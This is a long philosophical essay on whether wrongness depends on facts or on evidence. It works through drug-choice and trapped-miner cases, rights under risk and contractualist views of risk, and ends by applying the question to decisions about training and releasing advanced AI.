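Finally, an adviser may refuse to help. In 2014 Zimmerman suggested that when Jill asks Jack what she ought to do, she is asking what her duty would be later if both of them did what they ought to do in the meantime. Jack ought to share what he knows, so the answer is to give the cure. Kiesewetter replied with a case he calls Jackass, in which Jack knows the answer but just shrugs. Jill can work out that if he had behaved properly, it would have been her duty to give one of the risky drugs. So on Zimmerman's interpretation, the safe drug is definitely the wrong answer to her question, but a conscientious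 doctor would give it anyway.

Zimmerman had used this kind of case to argue against objectivism. Kiesewetter offers him a simple repair, which is to ask what Jill's duty would be if *she* did everything she ought to do in the meantime. Jack's failures then no longer affect the answer, and Jill can conclude that she ought to give the safe drug.

### The trapped miners

In *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), the philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane approach these questions through the meaning of "ought". They discuss ten miners who are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B. Flood water is rising, and the rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft but not both. Blocking one sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts will partly flood and the lowest miner will drown.

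| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| **Block shaft A** | All ten live | All ten die |
| **Block shaft B** | All ten die | All ten live |
| **Block neither** | Nine live | Nine live |

Andrić (2013) notes in *The Case of the Miners* that Parfit put forward the case in 1988. It has the same structure as the three-drug case, and blocking neither shaft corresponds to taking the safe drug. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft saves five people on average and blocking neither saves nine.

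Kolodny and MacFarlane noticed a puzzle about how people describe the choice. Four claims all sound true:

1. The miners are in shaft A or in shaft B.
2. If they are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A.
3. If they are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block shaft B.
4. The rescuers ought to block neither shaft.

But the first three claims seem to imply that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Pruss (2011), in *The Miner Puzzle*, points out that the contradiction relies on modus ponens, the rule that "if P, then Q" and "P" together imply "Q". If the miners are in fact in shaft A, this rule and the second claim imply that the rescuers ought to block shaft A.

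An objectivist can accept the first three claims and reject the fourth. A prospectivist who accepts the fourth seems forced to reject the second and third, since the fact that the miners are in shaft A doesn't by itself change the rescuers' evidence. That is a drawback, because almost everyone finds those two claims obvious. Someone who thinks "ought" is ambiguous can accept all four by reading the second and third objectively and the fourth relative to the evidence.

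Kolodny and MacFarlane reject these solutions. They keep all four claims and argue that modus ponens isn't always valid. On their account, roughly, "ought" is relative to a body of information, and an "if" clause temporarily adds to it. The second claim is true because blocking shaft A is best given what the rescuers know plus the supposition that the miners are there. It doesn't follow that blocking shaft A is best given only what the rescuers know, even if the miners are there. Once the rescuers learn that the miners are in shaft A, they can safely draw the conclusion, which is why Kolodny and MacFarlane think most everyday uses of modus ponens are unaffected.

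Giving up modus ponens, such a basic rule of logic, is a serious drawback. Willer (2012) accepts that the rule may have limits but denies that the miners case gives any compelling reason to think it fails there. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) agrees with Kolodny and MacFarlane that it fails, but proposes a different theory of "ought", based on how the context of a conversation divides up the possibilities.

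The second and third claims matter more to the dispute about wrongness than the details of the logic do. They seem to imply that the miners' location determines what the rescuers ought to do, as objectivists think. If Kolodny and MacFarlane are right, a prospectivist can make both claims without conceding anything to objectivism.

### Relative to whose information?

If "ought" is relative to information, philosophers have to specify whose information counts. According to Kiesewetter, Gunnar Björnsson and Stephen Finlay (2010) relate it to the speaker's information, while Kolodny and MacFarlane's account also allows it to depend on the person assessing the speaker's statement.

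If the speaker's information counts, both Jill and Jack speak the truth, because she ought to give the safe drug relative to her information and the cure relative to his. Kolodny and MacFarlane object, as Kiesewetter does to similar proposals, that the two would then be talking past each other. Björnsson and Finlay offer an explanation of why such exchanges still look like disagreements, but Kiesewetter thinks they have to give up the natural idea that Jack is answering Jill's question.

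The conversation makes better sense if the assessor's information counts. When Jill learns what Jack knows, she can judge her earlier conclusion by her new information and take it back. Bronfman and Dowell (2014), in *The Language of Reasons and Ought*, doubt that anyone needs such a radical theory. They argue that a standard account, on which the context of a statement helps to fix what "ought" means, can handle the cases that seem to support the radical theory.

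Kiesewetter's main objection to all such accounts is that they allow it to be true at the same time that Jill ought to give the safe drug and that she ought to give another one, although she can't do both. If assessors' information counts, the verdict on what she did can also keep changing. Someone who reads a new trial ten years later could truly say that she ought to have given a drug that no doctor of her time would have risked.

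Defenders of these accounts can reply that Jill can use only her own information when she decides, so she will still give the safe drug. Kiesewetter notes that Kolodny and MacFarlane seem to accept that the agent's evidence can be what matters when advice is impossible. Their theory may therefore be correct about the word "ought". But if Jill acted wrongly relative to one body of information and not another, a hospital that wants to know whether she acted wrongly still has to decide which one to judge her by.

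The problem of advice also arises for beliefs. In *What You Ought to Believe*, MacFarlane and Kolodny describe a coin toss that one person has seen and another hasn't. The one who hasn't seen it says he ought not to believe that it landed heads or that it landed tails. MacFarlane and Kolodny argue that a view on which what he ought to believe depends only on his justification can't explain how the person who saw the toss uses "ought" when she advises him.

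Kiesewetter uses a similar example to support prospectivism. People who care about the truth still ought to suspend judgement about a coin they haven't seen, because guessing would show that they don't take truth seriously. In the same way, Jill cares about what is actually good for John and gives the safe drug partly for that reason. Her concern for John also explains why Jack's information helps her. She could have correctly answered "What ought I to do?" without it, but she wants John to recover fully, and the information lets her bring that about.

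### Four bodies of evidence

Prospectivists who judge Jill by evidence may still disagree about which evidence counts. Suppose John's blood type determines which of the risky drugs will cure him, and Jill knows which drug works for each blood type. His blood type is in his file, but she gives him the safe drug without ever opening the file.

Zimmerman's earlier view counts all the evidence Jill possesses, while his revised view of 2014 counts only the evidence she has used. On both views, it isn't wrong for Jill to give the safe drug if she hasn't opened the file, because its contents are not yet her evidence. The views differ if she read the file last week but failed to make the connection, because she then possesses the evidence but hasn't used it.

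Mason's standard, what a reasonable person would believe in Jill's position, is harder to classify because its verdict depends on whether "Jill's position" includes her failure to open the file. A reasonable doctor who had read only what Jill has read would give the safe drug. But a reasonable doctor would presumably have opened the file, and then she would know which drug was the cure.

A broader view counts evidence that a person could readily have obtained. Kiesewetter defends a careful version that counts only the evidence Jill would have had if she had looked for it as she ought to have done. He thinks it would be too demanding to count the *best* evidence she could obtain. Suppose that the night before her decision, she has good reason to search the medical journals and does so without success. Unknown to her, a former colleague has just discovered the answer and would tell her if she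 phoned. She could have obtained this evidence, but nothing suggested that she should call him.

Judith Jarvis Thomson had been an objectivist for decades, but in 2008 she defended a still broader standard. According to Kiesewetter, she held that what a person ought to do depends roughly on the facts that are or could be available to some human being. He replies that the three-drug case refutes this view as well as objectivism. If Jill knew that someone knew which drug was the cure, choosing the safe drug would be wrong by Thomson's standard, even if Jill had no way of contacting that person.

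| Evidence that counts | Main defender | What Jill ought to do if she never opens the file |
|---|---|---|
| What she has used | Zimmerman since 2014 | Give the safe drug |
| What she possesses | Zimmerman in 2008 | Give the safe drug |
| What she would have if she looked as she ought | Kiesewetter | Give the cure while there is still time to read the file, and the safe drug after that |
| What some human being knows or could know | Thomson in 2008 | Give the cure, even if nobody can find the file |

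Kiesewetter's entry has two parts because he thinks a duty to do something later can change before the time comes. On the evening before the appointment, it is true that Jill ought to give the cure the next day, because she ought to read the file, which would identify the cure. If she goes to bed instead and has no time to read it in the morning, it is then true that she ought to give the safe drug. He compares this to "She has a new haircut", which may be true today and false in two months.

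The narrow standards suit someone who has to decide now, and the broader ones suit someone deciding how much effort to put into finding out more. The choice between them matters most when one party has information that others lack, as AI companies do about their own systems. A standard based on the evidence a person has used is the easiest to meet for someone who prefers not to know, so anyone who defends it must separately explain when people have to look for more evidence.

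### The duty to inquire

At first sight, prospectivism makes it hard to explain why anyone should look for evidence. If Jill's duty depends on the evidence she has, she could do her duty just as well without learning anything more. As Kiesewetter points out, she might even find it easier to reach a clear answer if she destroyed some of her evidence.

His view avoids this because what Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on what she would learn tonight if she looked as she ought to. Reading the file is therefore a way of finding out what she ought to do. This makes one duty depend on another, but it doesn't start a regress, because whether she ought to read the file now depends only on the evidence she already has.

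Most accounts derive the duty to look from more familiar duties. In *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, Pongiglione (2021) gives the example of a driver who should check that nobody is standing behind her car before she backs into a parking space, because she has a duty not to hurt anyone. Pongiglione borrows Gideon Rosen's term "procedural epistemic obligations" for duties to find out about things that might make an act impermissible.

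Someone who maximizes expected value can calculate how strong the duty is. Zimmerman assigns a value of 50 to a full cure, 40 to a partial cure and −100 to death. Suppose Jill could use a test to find out which risky drug to give.

- If the test is always right, its result raises the expected value of her best option from 40 to 50. The test is worth up to 10, and she ought to do it unless the cost or delay is worse than that.
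- If the test is right 99% of the time, the drug it picks has an expected value of 48.5, so the test is worth 8.5.
- If the test is right 90% of the time, the drug it picks has an expected value of only 35. She would give the safe drug whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing.

Information is valuable in this sense only if it could change what Jill does. If death counts as −10,000, even a test that is right 999 times in 1,000 is worthless, because the drug it indicates has an expected value of 39.95, which is no higher than that of the drug she would choose without the test.

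It is less clear how the duty to gather information arises in theories based on rules or duties rather than outcomes. Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argues that such theories can't properly account for this duty if they also make duties depend on the agent's beliefs. For example, a judge's only relevant duty might be not to convict anyone she believes to be innocent. If she leaves a new witness statement unread, she will go on believing that the defendant is guilty, and she will break no duty by convicting him. Reading the statement can't save her from breaking a duty and can only give her a new duty not to convict him.

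Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, defends these theories with principles for how much moral weight particular acts should have. Lee-Stronach (2020), in *The Problem of Ignorance*, prefers to measure the moral importance of information with decision theory, much as Jill can measure the value of her test. The judge might weigh the seriousness of convicting an innocent person, and the chance that the statement would change her mind, against the trouble of reading it.

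This seems the right way for her to think, but it requires her to care whether the people she convicts are innocent, not only whether she believes they are. A theory can make the judge's duty depend on her beliefs, but to explain why she should read anything, it must also require some concern for the facts.

Nobody has a precise rule for when to stop looking for more evidence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes a duty to question all one's beliefs as poor advice, and a duty to reflect to a reasonable degree as too vague to help. Smith says that people can often put off a decision until they know more, and often should. Jill can include waiting in her calculation as another option, and the harm it does depends on how fast John's condition is getting worse.

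A central subject of Inken Titz's work is the connection between prospectivism and inquiry. Titz (2023), in *Why Perspective Matters*, defends a version of perspectivism meant to explain how facts outside a person's perspective can guide that person, as they seem to when people deliberate or take advice. *A Zetetic Approach to Perspectivism* (2025) starts from inquiry, which is what "zetetic" refers to. This is a natural starting point because when Jill asks what she ought to do, she usually wants to learn something beyond her present evidence. But an account that ties her duty to the inquiry she ought to carry out also has to explain how much inquiry is enough, since she has other patients to see.

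### Is the later act wrong too?

Suppose a doctor gives a new patient a common drug without opening his file. The file records a severe allergy, and he dies. She should have looked, but it isn't obvious whether giving him the drug was also wrong. It was wrong if her evidence includes whatever she could easily have found out. If her evidence includes only what she already had, her wrong may instead have been not opening the file first.

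Her failure to look was a wrong in itself, whatever was in the file. If the file had recorded no allergy, the drug would have been the right one to give, but she should still have checked.

Giving the drug may also be wrong relative to the doctor's own evidence, even if that evidence doesn't include the contents of the file, because she knows that she hasn't read it. Suppose that one patient in 100 has an allergy that makes the drug lethal, and that a cure is worth 50, death −10,000 and no treatment 0. Giving the drug without checking then has an expected value of 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −50.5, which is worse than not treating the patient at all. Reading the file first, and withholding the drug if he is allergic, has an expected value of 0.99 × 50 = 49.5.

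That argument doesn't apply to every negligent doctor. One might have stopped reading medical journals years ago and so never have heard that the drug is dangerous for some patients. Clifford's shipowner still had grounds for doubt when his ship sailed, but nothing this doctor knows suggests a problem. If only the evidence she possesses counts, she acts rightly in giving the drug, and what she did wrong was to stop reading the journals. This seems correct, though she can still be blamed for the death.

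The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes how blame can depend on an earlier fault. On one account, a man who presses a button without knowing that it will start a treadmill with someone on it isn't directly to blame for starting it, but he may be indirectly to blame if his ignorance was his own fault. The doctor who stopped reading could be to blame for her patient's death in the same way.

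Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor's ignorance was her fault. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts volitionists, who think people are to blame for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better, with attributionists, who think people are to blame whenever their ignorance results from a lack of moral concern. If the doctor sincerely thought she already knew enough, a volitionist has to excuse her. For an attributionist, whether she is to blame depends on whether she would have kept reading if she had cared more about her patients.

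## When a justified risk harms someone: rights, complaints and hindsight, 1976–2025

The doctor who stopped reading medical journals may be to blame for her patient's death, because she could have known better. Other people cause a death despite taking every reasonable care. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) describes a man who keeps his car well maintained and always drives cautiously. Freak circumstances send the car out of control towards a pedestrian, and it will kill her unless she blows it up with an explosive device she is carrying.

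Setting out was not wrong relative to the driver's evidence, since the chance of an accident was tiny, but it was wrong relative to the facts, because the car was going to go out of control. McMahan takes the objectivist side and says that the driver acted without justification, though his ignorance fully excuses him. The more urgent question for the pedestrian is what she may do to him.

McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver because he is *liable*, meaning that killing him to save her life would not wrong him. He is liable without deserving to die. If he deserved it, there would be a reason to kill him even when nobody was in danger. He is liable because he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a small risk to others. The pedestrian could also have stayed at home, and McMahan admits that the moral difference between them is slight. It decides the matter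 only because they can't divide the harm. If she could save herself by injuring the driver and accepting a minor injury of her own, she might have to do that instead of killing him.

In another of McMahan's cases, a man is about to press "send" on a phone that a villain has secretly rigged to set off a bomb with someone tied to it. The caller, like Chen at her light switch, has no reason to think that pressing a button could hurt anyone. McMahan says the caller isn't liable, because making a phone call, unlike driving, is not a risky kind of activity. Yet the caller and the driver both act wrongly in the fact-relative sense and rightly in the evidence-relative sense, so neither kind of wrongness determines who is liable.

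Prospectivists can adapt this account. They seemed committed to saying that a pedestrian may not defend herself against a driver who acted permissibly on his evidence. They can now say that the driver became liable by taking a known risk, even though the risk was reasonable. But an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident also took a known risk, and it is harder to believe that he is liable. McMahan considers exempting him but can't find a principled way to distinguish him from someone driving a sick dog to the vet.

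### Paying for the harm and regretting it

If the car injures the pedestrian without killing her, she may want the driver to pay her medical bills. McMahan notes that the law wouldn't make a careful driver pay. He thinks it would be fairer if it did, though such a rule might have bad side effects. So compensation need not depend on fault, and could just be a way of deciding which of two innocent people should bear a loss.

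The driver will probably also feel terrible. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed such feelings in 1976, in a pair of papers on what they called moral luck. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people would try to console him, but they would think it strange if he got over it as quickly as a bystander. Williams called the driver's feeling "agent-regret".

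Nagel thought that a driver who killed a child entirely without fault had nothing to reproach himself for, so his case was not yet one of moral luck. But suppose the driver had neglected to have his brakes checked. If he kills a child, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child runs into the road, he will blame himself only slightly, if at all, for skipping the check. He had no control over whether a child would be there. Nagel saw a paradox in this, because people believe that nobody is to blame for what he can't control, yet constantly judge one another by results.

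Agent-regret gives objectivists less support than it may seem to. The faultless driver can wish he had stayed at home without thinking that he ought to have done so. Later events can also remove regret without changing whether a decision was justified. A mother who loves her son may be unable to regret having him, even if having a child at the time was unwise. The philosopher Jay Wallace holds that such a decision remains unjustified. Corbí, in *Justification, Attachments and Regret*, argues that this doesn't fit the importance Wallace gives to people's attachments. But Wallace seems right about the mother. Her love for her son is a reason to be glad she had him, but she didn't have that reason when she decided.

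### Rights that depend on someone else's evidence

The pedestrian seems to have a right that the driver not run her over, however careful he is. Philosophers usually think that a right of this kind corresponds to a duty, so she has it only if he owes her a duty not to run her over. If his duties depend on his evidence, so do her rights, and she can lack a right because of something he doesn't know.

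Zimmerman accepted this in 2008, calling some of the implications "subversive" but arguing that his view survived them. In *Perspectivism and Rights*, Bruno (2025) explains that Zimmerman replaces the right not to suffer harm with a right that other people not impose certain risks, where the risk depends on those people's evidence. This is less strange than it sounds, since diners surely have a right that a chef not serve them food she knows has been out of the fridge too long, even if by luck no dangerous bacteria have grown on it.

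Zimmerman thinks self-defence further supports his view, and a case of McMahan's shows how it might. A villain points a gun at you and starts to squeeze the trigger. Neither of you knows that the gun is empty. Most people think you would be justified in shooting him. Because he is in fact harmless, an objectivist has to say that shooting him would be unjustified but excusable.

Criminal trials are a harder test for Zimmerman's view. Suppose the prosecution, acting in good faith, makes a compelling case against an innocent man. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zimmerman's view implies that the man has no right to an acquittal. Zimmerman softens this by adding that the man doesn't deserve his punishment, since desert depends on the facts. This position is defensible as a judgment about jurors who did their job well.

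But suppose the defence has demolished the prosecution's case, and the jurors convict because unconscious racial bias leads them to misread the evidence. Surely this defendant had a right to an acquittal. Zimmerman could have said so in 2008, but on his 2014 view, the right depends on which beliefs the jurors would have left without their irrational ones, and on whether acquittal would be the best bet given those beliefs. The reviewer complains that this makes an easy question hard. It could also deprive the defendant of his right when he most needs it, because the jurors are prejudiced.

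The borrower who forgets his promise to return a book raises the same problem more simply. Bruno points out that people can lose rights by waiving them or by behaving badly, but on Zimmerman's view they can also lose them through events they neither control nor know about. The lender has neither waived her right nor behaved badly. Zimmerman might reply that the borrower broke an earlier duty to write himself a note. That would give the lender a complaint about the missing note, but not a right to have the book back now.

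### Bruno's alternative

In Bruno's own example, Sam wants to read his flatmate Rayan's diary, and she has never agreed to it. Her identical twin, whom Sam has never heard of, pretends to be Rayan and gives him permission. Three claims that all seem true then cause trouble for prospectivists:

1. If Rayan hasn't consented, she has a right that Sam not read her diary.
2. If she has this right, Sam has a duty to her not to read it.
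3. If Sam has this duty, he ought not to read it.

Together the claims imply that Sam ought not to read the diary. But nothing in his evidence counts against reading it, so a prospectivist has to reject one of them.

Zimmerman rejects the first, and Bruno thinks the consequences are unacceptable. Zimmerman allows that evidence about morality can mislead people too. On this view, if slaveholders in the ancient Hittite kingdom had no way of seeing that slavery was wrong, their slaves had no right to be free. A slave who concluded that he had this right would be mistaken, and a movement to free the slaves would be trying to create the right rather than make others respect it. The view also gives people rights they don't want. Fang, a traveller with a fatal penicillin allergy, can't make a foreign doctor understand her warning, and the doctor reasonably takes her distress as a plea for urgent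 treatment. Bruno argues that, on Zimmerman's view, Fang's right to good treatment becomes a right to penicillin.

Bruno rejects the third claim instead. Many philosophers accept that people may sometimes act against a right. If Rayan's twin were bleeding to death and the diary recorded the blood type they shared, Sam would be allowed to read it, but he would still owe Rayan an explanation. A freezing hiker may break into a locked cabin, but he should pay for the door. McMahan and others say the hiker *infringes* the owner's right, whereas a burglar *violates* it.

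Bruno extends this to ignorance. When the twin deceives Sam, Rayan still has her right and Sam still has his duty, but the duty gives him no reason to leave the diary alone, because he has no access to the facts behind it. This is the hardest part of Bruno's view to accept, since a duty that gives someone no reason to do anything hardly seems to be a duty. Bruno concedes that his proposal departs substantially from how people think about rights.

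He argues that the right still matters in two ways. First, Rayan can demand that Sam stop. If she sees him on a security camera and tells him over the intercom to put the diary down, he has new evidence and must at least find out what is going on. Second, the right explains what Sam owes her afterwards. If pranksters switch the signs on two cabins and you break into the wrong one, you owe its owner an explanation and probably some money once you discover the mistake. You would owe him nothing if he had sold the cabin the week before.

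This view explains the forgotten promise well. The lender keeps her right even while the borrower has forgotten his promise, and her asking for the book gives him a reason to return it. The view also plausibly explains the case of the careful driver, who infringes the pedestrian's right without acting wrongly relative to his evidence.

Bruno agrees with Zimmerman that people also have rights against risk. Suppose Rayan does consent, but Sam suspects that someone forced her to agree and reads the diary anyway. He hasn't invaded her privacy, but he has shown that he doesn't much care whether he does. Bruno thinks Sam then mainly owes her an apology, whereas someone who invades her privacy should focus on making up for the harm. A drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian is in a similar position to Sam.

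### Complaints before and after the outcome

A driver endangers a few people at a time, but a vaccine or an airline can expose millions to a small risk, so somebody is almost certain to be harmed. Much of the debate about whether that person has been wronged uses contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Under this theory, people can object to a principle only on their own behalf. Many small complaints can't together outweigh a large one, so it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort.

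Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. On the ex ante view, a complaint depends on a person's prospects before the outcome is known, so a 1 in 1,000 risk of death gives her a complaint one-thousandth as strong as certain death would. On the ex post view, a complaint depends on how people will fare afterwards. If somebody is almost sure to die, there is a full-strength complaint, even though nobody can yet say whose. The ex post view isn't a form of objectivism, because ex post contractualists consider the outcome they have reason to expect, which may not be the one that occurs (Endörfer 2025, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*).

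Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view. His main example, which Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out in order to criticise it, concerns a million children who will die of a virus unless they get one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
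- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 children whose names are known.

Everyone in this debate prefers vaccine 1 to vaccine 3, since losing the use of a leg is much less bad than dying. They disagree about vaccine 2. About 1,000 children will die if they all get it, so the ex post view favours vaccine 1. Frick favours vaccine 2, and asks what would be best for a single child, Ann, if she were the only patient. Rüger supposes that a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 2 then has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, and vaccine 1 has a value of 8. Vaccine 2 is better for Ann as long as her risk of death is below (10 − 8) / 10, or 1 in 5, and it is only 1 in 1,000. The same is true of every other child, so whoever chooses vaccine 2 can tell each of them, including those who die, that it was the best bet for them.

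Frick's argument relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, according to which we should choose an option if it has a higher expected value for every person than any alternative. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue against this principle in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2013). They think that if you can work out which option you would choose with full information, whatever that information turned out to be, you should choose it now. A fully informed contractualist would know that vaccine 2 would fail to save about 1,000 particular children, and would choose vaccine 1 whichever children they were. This reasoning doesn't require Jill to gamble in the three-drug case. With full information she would choose one of the two risky drugs, but she can't work out in advance which one.

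Rüger makes a related objection using a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. Twenty-five boxes have glass thick enough to stop bullets, but one weak box is made of ordinary glass. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose glass would splinter and disfigure the people inside. Disfigurement would reduce the value of each person's life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her.

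Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the weak one. If the villain shoots at the weak box, each hostage has an expected value of (25/26) × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each has (25/26) × 9.5 + (1/26) × 10, or about 9.52. The ex ante view therefore tells you to let him kill someone. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make that right. His point is strong, but if the hostages cared only about their own prospects, all 26 would vote for the shot at the weak box.

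*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what anyone knows. Presumably, whoever is in the weak box would then have a full complaint, because she is certain to die if the villain shoots at it. The proposal moves contractualism closer to objectivism. It also requires objective chances of the right sort, which Rüger doubts exist.

### What fifty cents can't settle

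Endörfer thinks the ex ante view does not do justice to the people who end up suffering. He borrows the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a 1 in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten injuries are expected.

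Suppose that $500,000 would fully compensate someone for losing an arm. Airlines could pay this to each injured person, or pay everyone at risk $0.50 in advance and nothing later. Both schemes would cost about $5 million and have the same expected value for each person, so the ex ante view gives Jeb no reason to reject the $0.50. Endörfer rightly calls this callous.

Defenders of the ex ante view might reply that people have a general duty to help someone in Jeb's position. Endörfer says that if this duty requires only taking him to hospital, the result is still callous. If it requires making him as well off as $500,000 would, the ex post view could permit air travel too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage. Contractualists usually prefer the ex ante view because the ex post view seems to ban any useful activity that is expected to injure someone badly.

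They might also say that people are risk-averse and would rather be insured. Endörfer answers that nearly anyone would give up this insurance for a large enough payment in advance, such as $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, but contractualists can't easily object to the total, because in their view only the burden on each individual counts. The reply is ingenious, but few airlines would offer the money, and the payment wouldn't cover the loss to Jeb, a farmer left with one arm.

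On either view, Jeb can be owed compensation even if no one wronged him. The promise of compensation can be part of what makes flying over his farm permissible.

### The same risk, separately or together

The two views differ most when many people face independent risks. Suppose a new technology gives each of the world's eight billion people an independent 1 in a million chance of dying. About 8,000 people will die, almost certainly between 7,700 and 8,300, and the chance that nobody will die is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰. Now suppose a second technology has a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone and otherwise harms nobody. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as before.

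| | Independent risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Each person's risk of death** | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| **Expected deaths** | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| **Chance that anyone dies** | Almost 100% | 1 in a million |
| **Strongest ex ante complaint** | One-millionth of a complaint against certain death | One-millionth of a complaint against certain death |
| **Strongest ex post complaint** | A full complaint against death | One-millionth of a complaint against certain death, if unlikely harms are discounted |

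The strongest ex post complaint is a million times as strong as the strongest ex ante one when the risks are independent, but the two can be equal when the risk is shared. Endörfer allows ex post contractualists to discount a harm that isn't foreseeable. By one of his tests, a harm is foreseeable only if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. The shared catastrophe almost certainly won't happen, so by this test it isn't foreseeable and can be discounted.

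His other test gives a different answer. He says that in simple cases a harm is expected when each of *n* people has roughly a 1/*n* chance of suffering it. For eight billion people, that is 1 in eight billion, and the shared risk is 8,000 times greater. The tests differ because this one concerns the expected number of victims, while the first concerns the chance that there will be any. A large expected number makes it almost certain that somebody will suffer when the risks are independent, but not when either everyone or no one will be harmed.

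Ex post contractualists who use the test of near-certainty will object much more strongly to the technology that kills 8,000 people than to the one that might kill everybody, which seems perverse. Zameska discusses a principle that would avoid this result by treating cases alike if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the possible losses are spread across outcomes. But many people would think the shared risk is *worse*, because it could end human history. Contractualists can't easily agree, since they count only the complaints of individuals, not the overall value of an outcome. Compensation doesn't help either, because after the catastrophe there would be nobody left to pay or receive it. Advanced AI could pose a shared risk of this kind to people who never consented to it.

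### Judging decisions by their results

People often think worse of a decision when they know it turned out badly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five studies of this effect in undergraduates. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students read that the operation had succeeded or that the man had died, and rated the decision on a seven-point scale.

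Students rated a doctor's decision to operate on a man lower when the man died, even though they knew everything relevant that the doctor had known. The operation was a reasonable risk. It raised the man's life expectancy from another 10 years to an average of 13.8, because he had a 92% chance of surviving it and could then expect to live 15 years. Other students judged monetary gambles in the same way. Those the researchers asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings.

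An objectivist can accept this, because Baron and Hershey asked how good the decision was, and Moore could agree that a doctor may decide well and still do the wrong thing. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery's *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019) is more relevant because they asked about wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment. When different people judged the lucky and unlucky versions of a case, the outcome affected all four judgements. When the same people saw both versions side by side, the vast majority judged the two agents equally blameworthy and their acts equally wrong. Judgements about punishment still depended more on the outcome.

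If those considered judgements are right, Nagel's paradox largely disappears. The judgements also count against objectivism, which implies that two people who take the same reckless risk can differ in whether they act wrongly, just because one of them is lucky. Objectivists can't claim that ordinary opinion supports them here, although a survey can't refute a moral theory.

Kneer and Machery also found why the outcome mattered to people who saw only one version. People who saw a bad outcome thought that it had been more likely and that the agent had been more negligent. So someone who says "He shouldn't have done that" after an accident may sound like an objectivist but be judging the driver by the evidence, and overestimating how much evidence of danger there was.

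This is a reason to distrust intuitions about cases in which the reader knows the outcome, as with Chen's bomb. Flipping the switch is harder to see as permissible when you already know that twenty people will die. The effect doesn't explain every intuition that favours objectivism, since it still seems right to warn Chen before anything has happened. It is also less of a problem for the three-drug case, because people judge that Jill should give the safe drug without knowing which of the others would have killed John.

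## Could AI development be wrong in fact but right on the evidence? 2023–2026

A company that can build a more capable AI model must decide whether to train it and then whether to release it. Some of the people making these decisions think the technology could be catastrophic. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in 2023, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) cites both statements and argues that the leading companies are acting wrongly.

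Whether he is right may depend on whether one judges by the facts or by the evidence. As with Mason's driver at the junction, there are four combinations. For simplicity, the table assumes that only consequences matter.

| | Right on the evidence | Wrong on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the facts** | Thorough tests show that the danger is tiny compared with the benefits. The company releases the model, and it does a lot of good. | The company has no good grounds for thinking the danger acceptable. It releases the model anyway, and nothing goes wrong. |
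| **Wrong on the facts** | The tests are just as thorough, but the model has a flaw that nobody could have found, and it causes a catastrophe. | The company ignores signs of danger, and the model causes a catastrophe. |

A company could therefore act wrongly in fact but rightly on the evidence. Few people would deny this. People disagree instead about whether companies' evidence supports what they are doing.

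Holding a model back can also turn out badly. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They were sure they were saving the world, but in his view they made nuclear power so expensive that people burned more fossil fuel. One of his readers replied that the activists couldn't have foreseen this with the information they had. If Aaronson and his reader are both right, the campaign was wrong in fact but right on the evidence. The same would be true if a company sensibly withheld a model that was in fact harmless and would have saved millions of lives.

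### The Trinity test

Häggström's example of a gamble that turned out well is the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it wouldn't, and three studied the question more closely. Their report concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The project went ahead with the test. The atmosphere didn't ignite, and physicists now know that it couldn't have.

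The report is dated 1946, after the test, so its last sentence doesn't show exactly what the people in charge had read beforehand. But the question was presumably no more settled before the explosion than after it.
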